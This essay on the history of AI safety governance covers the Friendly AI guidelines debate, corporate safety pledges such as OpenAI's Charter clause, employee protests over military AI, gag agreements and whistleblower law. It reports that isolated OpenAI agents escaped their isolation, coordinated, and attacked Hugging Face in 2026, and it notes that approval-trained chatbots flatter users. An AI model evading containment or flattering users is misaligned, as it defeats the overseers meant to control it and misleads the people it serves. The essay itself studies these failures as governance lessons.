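The institute relied on persuasion. Yudkowsky wrote that "informal pressures are strongly preferable to formal requirements", partly because outsiders couldn't check the things that mattered most. He compared his proposals with the Foresight guidelines, which required a replicator's instructions to become unreadable after any copying error. An inspector could check this fairly easily. An inspector might also be able to confirm that an AI had some of the features on Yudkowsky's list, but not that its programmers had been honest with themselves when they taught it right from wrong. He thought legal requirements would work about as well as a law requiring tidy code, because programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked tidy.

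Yudkowsky also opposed a review board of distinguished scientists. He argued that a board would do some good if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, but that it would also impose its ideas on every project that was more competent. He preferred to trust the leading researchers because he thought the most advanced projects would attract the brightest people. He objected to oversight by Congress for the same reason. He expected either body to enforce the rules it found most plausible, which would probably be "unbreakable" commands like those in science fiction.

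The institute's alternative was "selective support", which meant working on the technology it wanted to come first and urging other projects to adopt its ideas. Drexler praised the 2001 text, and Goertzel called it "the most intelligent writing about AI" he had read in years. But no project outside the institute is known to have formally committed to the guidelines.

### The dispute of May 2003

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked the guidelines on both lists on May 9, 2003. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) called their neglect of politics "a fundamental error". "History vividly teaches the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals," he wrote. He argued that individual researchers might make the breakthroughs, but wealthy organisations would buy or seize them. The most powerful AIs would run on machines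 costing $5 billion, not on a researcher's $5,000 computer. Their owners would choose what the AIs valued, which would mean profit for a company and power for a government. He thought only a strong public movement could make such owners protect everyone else, through regulation and an agency to monitor the work.

Hibbard also complained that the guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. An owner could define them to suit itself and still claim to comply. The phrase "Adopt safe practices" in the amateur biologists' codes of 2011 had much the same weakness.

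In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) replied that "there are few people who want to destroy the world on purpose" and that the danger was somebody doing it by accident. He argued that a company trying to build a superintelligence to serve its own profits would fail at even that, because it wouldn't understand AI well enough to get what it asked for. He conceded that the definitions were incomplete, but said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. He saw no chance of forcing Friendly AI on builders who opposed it.

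He had already written in the 2001 text that he "would expect the final set of regulations adopted to be completely unworkable." Now he listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard was making and rejected all of them. They included the ideas that an AI's power depends on the computing resources behind it, that everyone's AI improves gradually at about the same rate, that giving an AI a chosen set of values is easy, and that an official could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe.

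Goertzel suggested that the two men really disagreed about speed. A gradual approach to AGI would leave time for regulators and peer review, while a hard takeoff would not. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) accepted that timing mattered and said he expected decades of slow progress. He thought regulation would be counter-productive until machines showed real intelligence. Once regulation came, designers would have to satisfy regulators that their work was safe, as the makers of other dangerous products do. He argued that projects that refused would struggle to hide their large computers and skilled staff.

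The institute asked Hibbard to draft an enforceable regulation, and he did. After it revised its theory, he agreed in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that the theory no longer contained the undefined words, but said that it still discounted politics.

### Who was right?

Hibbard was right about the economics, since the strongest AI systems belong to very rich companies and run on computers that cost billions of dollars. He also expected dangerous systems to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots. Yudkowsky's list of rejected assumptions was a poor guide here, because computing power has mattered enormously and the leading companies have stayed fairly close together.

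Yudkowsky was right about the engineering. Companies train modern models on vast amounts of data and can't determine a model's values from its code, so an official could not tell whether a model was safe by inspecting its design. Hibbard's regulation might have made things worse. He wanted AIs to learn from human happiness, which they would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Training an AI this way would reward it for producing smiles by any means available. Companies have since found that chatbots trained on users' approval tend to flatter those users.

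The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports Yudkowsky's fear of accidents, since nobody at OpenAI wanted it. It also counts against his faith in leading researchers, because OpenAI's were among the most capable in the world and still weren't careful enough. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's legal commitments, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test in June but advised that they need not stop it. The company took a week to realise that its own models were the attackers.

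Yudkowsky can reply that he had allowed for this, since he warned in 2003 that people with "truly insane amounts of computing power" might produce AI without understanding it. That is a fairly good description of how the industry developed. But if AI could be built that way, he could no longer count on the leading projects to be the safest, which had been his main argument against regulation.

He was also too optimistic about rivalry. He wrote that anyone who deeply understood the prisoner's dilemma, the problem A and B face, could nearly always find a way to cooperate. The heads of AI companies presumably understand it very well, but in July 2026 their senior employees asked the government for help with slowing down.

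Governments did not behave quite as either man expected. Hibbard thought unregulated AI would be politically impossible once machines became impressive, but laws have come slowly and President Trump has rejected calls for more. Some legislators have avoided the problem of inspecting designs by regulating companies' conduct. In California, for example, a company can face penalties for breaking its own published safety framework.

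### What a builder offered

Goertzel took the risk seriously but didn't accept the institute's conclusions. He told the lists in 2003 that he expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* (2010), he set out the claim that an AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably take off fast and destroy what people value. He said the argument made sense if one accepted the premises, but he did not. *Goertzel on Friendly AI* reproduces a passage in which he explained that he thought human values were fairly robust and the path to AGI somewhat gradual. He also doubted that anybody could prove an AGI safe.

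Goertzel's most specific statement of what a builder should do came two years later, in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012). The paper drew on OpenCog, the open-source AGI project that Goertzel and Pitt worked on. It recommended teaching an AGI ethics in stages as it developed, keeping the early steps of self-improvement "relatively slow" with close human involvement, and advancing the theory of AGI ethics alongside the software. It attached no number, date or stopping point to these recommendations, so a critic who thought OpenCog was moving too fast could not have shown that the project had broken a commitment.

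But the critic could have looked at the code, since outsiders can find flaws in an open project's design and implementation. Goertzel and Pitt distrusted "self-appointed elite groups" that claimed to know what was best for everyone. Secrecy doesn't reliably keep AGI from bad people, since a member of a closed group may defect or somebody may seize control of it. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged that terrorists could copy an open project and turn it into something dangerous. They answered that terrorists had so far made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks and online, mostly because few of them had the skills, but conceded that nobody could say how long this would last. Their answer is weaker if AI supplies the missing skills.

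They also doubted that governments would restrain AGI. Before a dramatic breakthrough, they argued, officials would be unable to tell AGI research from useful software such as search engines. A workshop of about a dozen experts had failed to agree on a definitive test. After a breakthrough, countries that banned the work would fall behind those that didn't, and secret violations of a ban would be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

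Their last recommendation was to build AGI sooner, before computers became so powerful that careless people could build it by brute force. Yudkowsky had said something very similar in 2001. The builder and his best-known critic therefore agreed that delay was dangerous, and neither asked anyone to stop. This left them in a weak position to put pressure on a project, because the usual threat against careless builders is to slow their work. OpenCog itself never became powerful enough for its developers to lose much by keeping self-improvement slow.

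By January 2012, Goertzel and the institute's director agreed on several points. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), both thought that AGI was likely in the 21st century and that people were unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily.

### How many developers were listening?

A phone call in May 2011 gives some idea of how far these arguments had spread. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was sympathetic to the institute, talked to Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, with Dario Amodei, who would later lead Anthropic, also on the call. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn said that AI developers he had met were not necessarily aware of the safety problem. He added in a later email that when they were aware of it, this could often be traced to the institute. He knew of two to five safety-conscious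 research groups, depending on how one counted.

Tallinn's evidence is only anecdotal, and he may have heard most from people who already knew the institute. But he quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, as telling other developers that they "really should listen" to Yudkowsky, even if it was annoying to admit he was right.

Karnofsky doubted that the institute's research would ever be useful. He expected later researchers with better tools to redo it quickly, and he thought an AGI would probably work like a map program, which suggests routes but leaves the driving to people. He argued that developers would not let an unsafe system act freely in the world because they would have no good reason to. Tallinn replied that a programming team always wants more programmers and would soon put an early AGI to work on its own code. Tallinn's forecast has turned out to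 be the better one, since companies now sell agents that act for their users and use AI to build its successors.

Amodei instead criticized the division into "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI as so vague that it might not apply to what actually happened. He suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might soon change everyone's view of intelligent systems. Tallinn thought this unlikely for any such company except Google. Amodei was largely right. The detailed designs of 2001 had little to do with how companies built their models, although the general warning lasted much longer than the guidelines.

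### DeepMind's ethics board

The warning reached rich builders partly through investors. DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build AGI, raised £2 million early on, including £1.4 million from the American investor Peter Thiel, according to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*. Thiel was not an especially cautious backer. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference the institute organised, he had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long.

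When Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014, it promised to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology. This was probably the first safety promise by a company rich enough to make a serious attempt at AGI. DeepMind's founders could ask for the board because Google wanted their team and they could refuse to sell. In Maurer's terms, they had private power, most of which they gave up when they signed the deal.

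Within weeks, Lin and Selinger asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* (2014) what had worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on a board. They could only guess, because Google had not explained what the board would do. Google also did not publish a list of members or a record of decisions, so outsiders could not tell whether the board had ever met or had refused Google anything.

DeepMind later set up a much more visible research unit on ethics and society. Its outside fellows included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Artificial intelligence, ethics and public confidence* (2023). A research unit with advisers can publish criticism, but that is far less power than a veto over a product.

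DeepMind's founders kept seeking more independence from Google for years. By 2019 DeepMind was losing £477 million a year, and Google wanted products in return for its money. The talks ended in 2021 without giving DeepMind the independence it wanted, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its AI labs. The ethics board may have done useful work in private, but there is no public evidence that it ever made Google give anything up.

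### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI began as a non-profit laboratory and first published its Charter in April 2018, as Willison (2026) notes. In it, OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

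Most pledges of restraint only delay the builder, but this unusual promise would require OpenAI to give up the race. If OpenAI kept it, the second-placed builder would no longer have a reason to cut corners, and the leader could slow down without fear of being overtaken.

The clause is more definite than anything in the Friendly AI guidelines, but it leaves nearly every judgment to OpenAI, including whether a rival shares its values, whether the rival takes safety seriously and how close the rival is to AGI. It also applies only if the rival gets close "before we do". A company that believes it will be first therefore has no reason to step aside, and if two companies are equally close, each can say the clause doesn't apply to it. According to Not For Private Gain, Sam Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

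The cost of obeying has also grown. In April 2026 investors valued Anthropic, the rival with the best-known claim to be safety-conscious, at about $800 billion, roughly the same as OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped competing, its shares could lose much of their value.

A promise that depends on AGI can also be dropped before anyone has to decide whether AGI has arrived. Under an earlier version of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI was achieved. Willison reports that this clause appeared to end on April 27, 2026. Nobody had triggered it, and the two companies could remove it because they were the only parties to the deal.

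The Charter might also have been lost when OpenAI restructured to attract investors. A comparison by Not For Private Gain shows that an earlier plan would by default have left the new company without the promise to step aside. Campaigners and two state attorneys general had more influence on the final version. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed that October, requires the new company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles" it will use to pursue its mission, and to report publicly on its progress at least once a year. A San Francisco court will settle disputes.

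This gives the clause some legal backing, though perhaps not much. The duty to publish is plain, and anyone can check online whether OpenAI is meeting it. It is less clear that a court would order OpenAI to help a competitor because of a document that, according to the agreement, only "describes" its principles. A competitor also has no obvious way to enforce the clause, since only California and OpenAI are parties to the agreement.

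Six months later OpenAI published a new statement of principles that did not mention stepping aside. The 2018 Charter, with the clause intact, was still on OpenAI's website when the Not For Private Gain campaign checked in September 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, therefore goes slightly too far in concluding from the new statement that the company had abandoned the commitment. Not For Private Gain added that OpenAI had given little public sign of how it now regarded the promise, and asked the company to explain in its first annual report how it would carry it out.

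Another term of the same agreement shows that a company is much easier to hold to a specific commitment. The non-profit that controls OpenAI had one year to appoint a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card* records that it named Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Critics called this the bare minimum, but they could check that the non-profit had met the deadline. The clause on stepping aside has no date, and only OpenAI can say when its conditions are met.

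On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, as a starting point for shared safety standards. A shared limit is much easier for a company to offer than the 2018 clause, which would require OpenAI to give up the race alone. With a shared limit, every company would stop at the same point, so none would lose its place to a competitor.

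## Refusing to do the work and speaking out from inside

A company cannot build anything without its engineers, which gives them leverage that the critics who argued with AGI projects on mailing lists in 2003 lacked. Engineers can refuse to work on a project, threaten to resign, or leave and tell the public what they saw.

### When refusal gives staff power

Suppose each engineer who resigns costs a company $1 million in recruitment, training and delay. The company would then lose money by keeping a contract that would earn $5 million if more than five engineers resigned over it, or one that would earn $1 billion if more than 1,000 did. If other firms had just laid off thousands of similar engineers, each replacement might cost only $200,000, and the thresholds would rise to 25 and 5,000 resignations.

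Staff have the most power when their skills are scarce, many of them refuse, and nobody is ready to replace them. They also have more power when the project is a small part of the company's business, because employees who have never worked on it can then threaten much more business than the contract is worth. A company that makes only missiles is less exposed because its engineers knew what it made when they joined.

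Refusal has a free-rider problem. An engineer who resigns loses a salary, while colleagues who stay share the benefit if the company backs down. A petition makes refusal safer, because an employer can't easily punish thousands of people. But people who sign risk much less than people who resign, so the employer learns less about who would really leave.

### Physicists turn down money for a missile shield

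President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars, with a speech in March 1983. He wanted a shield that would destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. In spring 1985 the programme's office for basic research began recruiting university scientists. It received about 3,000 inquiries and presented them as proof of enthusiasm.

Physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois responded with a petition whose signatories promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They were withholding their institutions' prestige at least as much as their labour. In the text, which the American Physical Society reproduces, they wrote that researchers who took part would lend their institutions' names to a dubious programme when its backers wanted prestige to win over Congress.

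The organisers counted signatures by department so they could tell Congress where most physicists had refused. By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. According to a newspaper report that October, quoted alongside UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985), nearly 60 per cent of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments had signed. Physics Today reported that 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments reached by a British version had signed it.

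People at industrial and government laboratories could not easily sign the pledge because they had little control over their funding sources, and for some, signing would have amounted to a promise to resign. A group that included Kenneth Thompson, co-creator of Unix, wrote a milder text for them, *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which asked Congress to keep SDI at the scale of exploratory research.

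This was a serious weakness, because laboratories and contractors did most of the work. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, pointed out that very little of the programme was basic research, and said he thought only a small percentage of technical people had signed. Physicists were also divided. In a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists, 54 per cent thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent disagreed, but 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on it.

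The Pentagon could also retaliate. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defense, told senators he was not particularly interested in funding people who spoke out against the department's aims. Physics Today reported that SDI and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed.

### David Parnas resigns

The best-known refusal came from David Parnas, a computer scientist who had long worked on software for the US Navy. In 1985 he joined an SDI panel on battle-management computing for $1,000 a day. He resigned that June and sent the programme a set of short essays explaining why he thought nobody could write trustworthy software for the missile shield.

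Parnas argued, roughly, that programmers need to know what a system will face, but the Soviet Union would choose the missiles and decoys and keep them secret. He also argued that large programs always contain serious errors when first used, and that engineers normally find those errors through realistic use. The only realistic test of this system would be a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas thought that better programming languages, artificial intelligence and mathematical proofs of correctness wouldn't solve this, because programmers still wouldn't know what the enemy would do.

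Supporters replied that the telephone network was also enormous and worked very well. But telephone engineers had years of daily calls to find faults, and no enemy was trying to confuse the exchanges. A stronger reply was that even an imperfect defence might deter an attack, and Worden complained that physicists kept attacking a "perfect defense" the programme was not seeking. Reagan's stated purpose had been to let both sides give up their missiles, and Parnas answered that a defence of unknown reliability would not do that.

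The panel carried on without him and concluded that the software was feasible if designers chose a more decentralised system. His resignation still mattered because he couldn't be dismissed as a pacifist or an outsider.

Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for, but the programme's budget still rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987. SDI never produced the shield. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, the Clinton administration renamed the programme and concentrated on shorter-range missiles. The refusers may have strengthened the sceptics in Congress, as they had hoped, but the technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War explain the outcome at least as well. Physicists who had never wanted SDI money also gave up nothing by signing the pledge.

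### Google staff and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to find objects in drone video, partly to help select targets. Google supplied software for it under a contract worth a few million dollars, and many employees learned of this only in early 2018. In a letter, they told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war", and asked him to cancel the contract and publish a policy against building warfare technology. Google said the software was for non-offensive purposes and that it flagged images for people to review.

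Roughly 4,000 employees signed the letter and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. If each resignation cost Google $1 million, those 12 would have cost it more than a contract of that size could earn. Bloomberg also reported that nine engineers had declined to build an "air gap" (the isolation of a computer system from other networks) that Google needed to win sensitive government contracts. Google put the work off, though it could probably have found others to do it.

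At the start of June 2018, Google told staff that it would not renew the Maven contract. A week later it published its *AI Principles*, which ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Google let the contract expire in March 2019. The staff had changed what Google did, but the data company Palantir took over the work, so the Pentagon still got its software.

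A flagrant case, such as a self-guided missile, would clearly have broken the clause on weapons. It was less clear whether the clause covered Maven itself, since Google could have argued that the principal purpose of labelling objects in a video is not to injure anyone. Pichai also said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018). CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that he did not specify how anyone would hold the company to its principles.

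### Why the weapons clause lasted, and why it fell

The clause lasted six years and eight months. Early on, in October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the required certifications, so it may have been unlikely to win the contract anyway.

Google then took on more military business without changing the clause. In 2021 it and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel that barred them from denying service to particular parts of the government. Google said the work was not directed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. But Breese (2026) recounts in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that training materials leaked in 2022 showed Israeli ministries, including defence,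 could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. In December 2022 Google won a share of another Pentagon cloud contract, worth $9 billion in total. The clause hardly restricted sales of general-purpose services, because injury is not their principal purpose. Outsiders could not see what customers did with these services, so they could not check whether Google was keeping its word.

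Google deleted the clause on February 4, 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the executive James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and should work with companies to support national security, according to Fortune (2025). The argument has merit, because an American company's refusal does not stop China from building military AI. But the same argument could have been made in 2018, when Google's staff already knew that other countries had militaries.

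A company that avoided military work now had to turn away far more money, because language models are useful for everything from planning to surveillance. The people who wanted the promise kept were also in a weaker position. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that layoffs had reduced tech workers' bargaining power, and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. In 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus. Google also needed no outside party's consent to delete the promise, whereas OpenAI's Charter is at least backed by an agreement with California's attorney general.

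Google's new principles promise "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" in line with international law and human rights, as quoted in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025). It's hard to imagine what would clearly break this promise, whereas a critic could have pointed to a weapon as evidence that Google had broken the old one.

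### Staff protests over military AI in 2025 and 2026

A protest by Microsoft employees did get a result in 2025. They had campaigned for more than a year against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft fired several of them for disruptive protests. In August the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft investigated, found support for parts of the report in its own records, and cut off some of the unit's services in September, but it kept its other contracts with the military. The employees had raised the issue, but Microsoft acted only after it had evidence of a specific breach of its terms of service.

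Google's staff had less success the following spring. On April 27, 2026, over 580 of them asked Pichai to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. They argued that Google couldn't see how anyone used its models on air-gapped networks, so it couldn't notice or stop misuse. The Next Web reports that the signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and that a third of them asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. Google still signed an agreement that allows "any lawful" use of its Gemini models. The agreement says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that it doesn't oblige the Pentagon to respect those limits.

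| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Signatures** | About 4,000 | Over 580 at first, later about 1,000 |
| **Share of the parent company's staff** | About 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 150 |
| **Money at stake** | A few million dollars | A foothold in a market worth billions |
| **Rivals** | Palantir took over the work | OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia agreed to similar terms |
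| **Result** | Google let the contract expire | Google kept the contract |

Refusal had also become riskier for the company. When Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon within hours of that order, then faced dissent from staff, a boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance that Google's lacked. Pressure from staff and customers together may have won that guarantee, although OpenAI had published only part of its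 contract.

Staff at Google DeepMind in London then tried to form a union. Their demands include the return of the weapons clause, an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). Members of the Communication Workers Union there backed the bid by 98 per cent, but the wider staff had not voted. In May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). On November 12, the unions asked a government committee to order a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026).

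Steinhorn (2026) argues in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that this office is unusually strong because its researchers are hard to replace, it has had no layoffs in years, and its models need constant maintenance. Organisers also want to act before AI can do more of their work, which would make them easier to replace. However, Google's lawyers have a good counter-argument, because a union that wins recognition through the British legal procedure can only require an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The union could still strike, but nobody involved says that a strike is close.

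Even if Google granted individuals a right to refuse military work, their refusals might not stop a project. If 100 of 1,000 researchers declined, managers could give the work to the other 900. The right would protect the consciences and careers of those who refused, but it would slow a project only if they had skills that nobody else on the staff had.

### Paying people not to criticise

An employee who can't stop a project can still tell the public about it. AI companies are secretive, and their staff often know about a danger long before anyone else. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been making departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement forbade those who signed to mention that it existed.

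Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. Few people can afford to do that, and the public can't tell a critic who was paid to keep quiet from someone with no complaints.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known it had threatened to. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. It reversed course quickly because it needed to keep hiring researchers, who had just learned that they might lose pay if they criticised it.

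### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter about the "right to warn". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no financial punishment for it;
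- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- freedom for staff to discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide when the other channels had failed. No leading company is known to have adopted all four requests. OpenAI had already dropped its exit terms, and it later published its internal policy on raising concerns. In July 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had barred criticism and said it would not enforce those terms. That October, it promised in its safety policy not to use such terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

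Google DeepMind kept a lifetime ban on criticism in its British contracts for more than two years after the letter. The ban became a public issue only when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October 2026 over the company's military work and disclosed it. She had been ready to lose her job, she told Breese, but "being sued by Google is different". In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported that new hires would not be bound by the clause but existing contracts were unchanged. By December, Steinhorn writes, the company was looking to amend those too.

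Liguori had failed to end the Pentagon contract, but within weeks she got most of what she wanted on the gag clause. Google lost little by giving up a clause that it would have looked terrible enforcing, whereas it would have lost much more by ending the contract.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which also requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks, turned part of the letter into law from January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief their directors quarterly.

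The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who works on making models more capable may fall outside it. A "catastrophic" risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The act gives no general right to go to the press. California's older whistleblower law covers employees more widely, but mainly for reports of illegal conduct, a limit the letter's signatories had complained about.

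### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

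Coxon was a capabilities researcher speaking to the public, so SB 53 would probably have done little for him. He was persuasive because he gave up money by leaving two months before any of his shares vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Critics often suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, but it is hard to suspect this of someone who has just given up his shares.

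According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), Coxon's posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as those of Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI over safety in 2024, though views count everyone who scrolled past. The reaction inside Anthropic was more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published his essay on slowing down four days after Coxon resigned.

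Amodei gave reasons for the essay other than Coxon's resignation, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer. An earlier resignation suggests how much the timing mattered. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) covered Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic that February, but no comparable proposal followed. By September the public had seen agents do real damage. Coxon probably made the debate happen sooner and made it harder for company leaders to stay out of it, but neither company stopped work because he left.

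People disagree about whether researchers like Coxon should leave. Someone who stays can argue against a bad decision before the company makes it, and if the most worried people go, less worried ones will take their jobs. Liguori believed this, and spent about a year trying to change Google from inside before she gave up. A resignation can also draw attention only once, and afterwards the researcher no longer sees what the company is doing. But a researcher who stays also helps the company compete, and Coxon's work on pretraining was the kind that made its models stronger.

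## Gatekeepers who can refuse service: DNA suppliers and web browsers

An employer can often replace an engineer who refuses a project, but it is much harder to replace a supplier that a whole field depends on or an approval that every customer insists on. A *gatekeeper* is a person or organization that can withhold a product, money or approval that a builder needs. The journal editors who held back fission papers in 1940 were gatekeepers, as was the NIH when it funded much of American gene splicing.

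A technical community has far fewer people to persuade if it focuses on gatekeepers instead of every builder. Around 2009, laboratories all over the world were ordering synthetic genes, but the trade magazine GEN counted only 40 to 50 companies that made them. But refusing service can go against a gatekeeper's own interests. A DNA company that turns a customer away loses the sale, perhaps to a competitor that asks fewer questions, while a browser maker loses no sale when its browser stops accepting a security company's certificates.

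### How a supplier screens a DNA order

A scientist who wants a gene types its sequence into a supplier's website and pays, often by credit card. The supplier makes the DNA and ships it. Nearly all orders are for ordinary research, but scientists had used synthetic DNA to make poliovirus by 2002 and the 1918 influenza virus by 2005. In 2006 journalists from the Guardian ordered a piece of smallpox DNA for delivery to a home address, as the think tank IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* recounts.

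A careful supplier checks an order in three steps:

1. Software compares the sequence with databases of known organisms. Under the American guidance of 2010, which EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) describes, it takes each stretch of 200 DNA letters, and the proteins that stretch could encode, and looks for the closest match. It flags the order if that match is unique to a pathogen or toxin on an official list.
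2. A biologist looks at anything the software flags. Many of these hits are false alarms, because dangerous microbes share a lot of routine genes with harmless ones.
3. Staff check the customer's identity, employer and purpose, and look for warning signs such as a post office box instead of a street address.

In July 2009, a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30 per cent of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a deadly fever, from Blue Heron Biotechnology, a supplier near Seattle. Screening software flagged the order. Blue Heron's reviewers concluded that the laboratory probably wanted the genes for a vaccine, and the company filled the order. According to *Double-Edged DNA*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the company had found many pathogen sequences through screening but no customer with malicious intent.

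### The standards war of 2009

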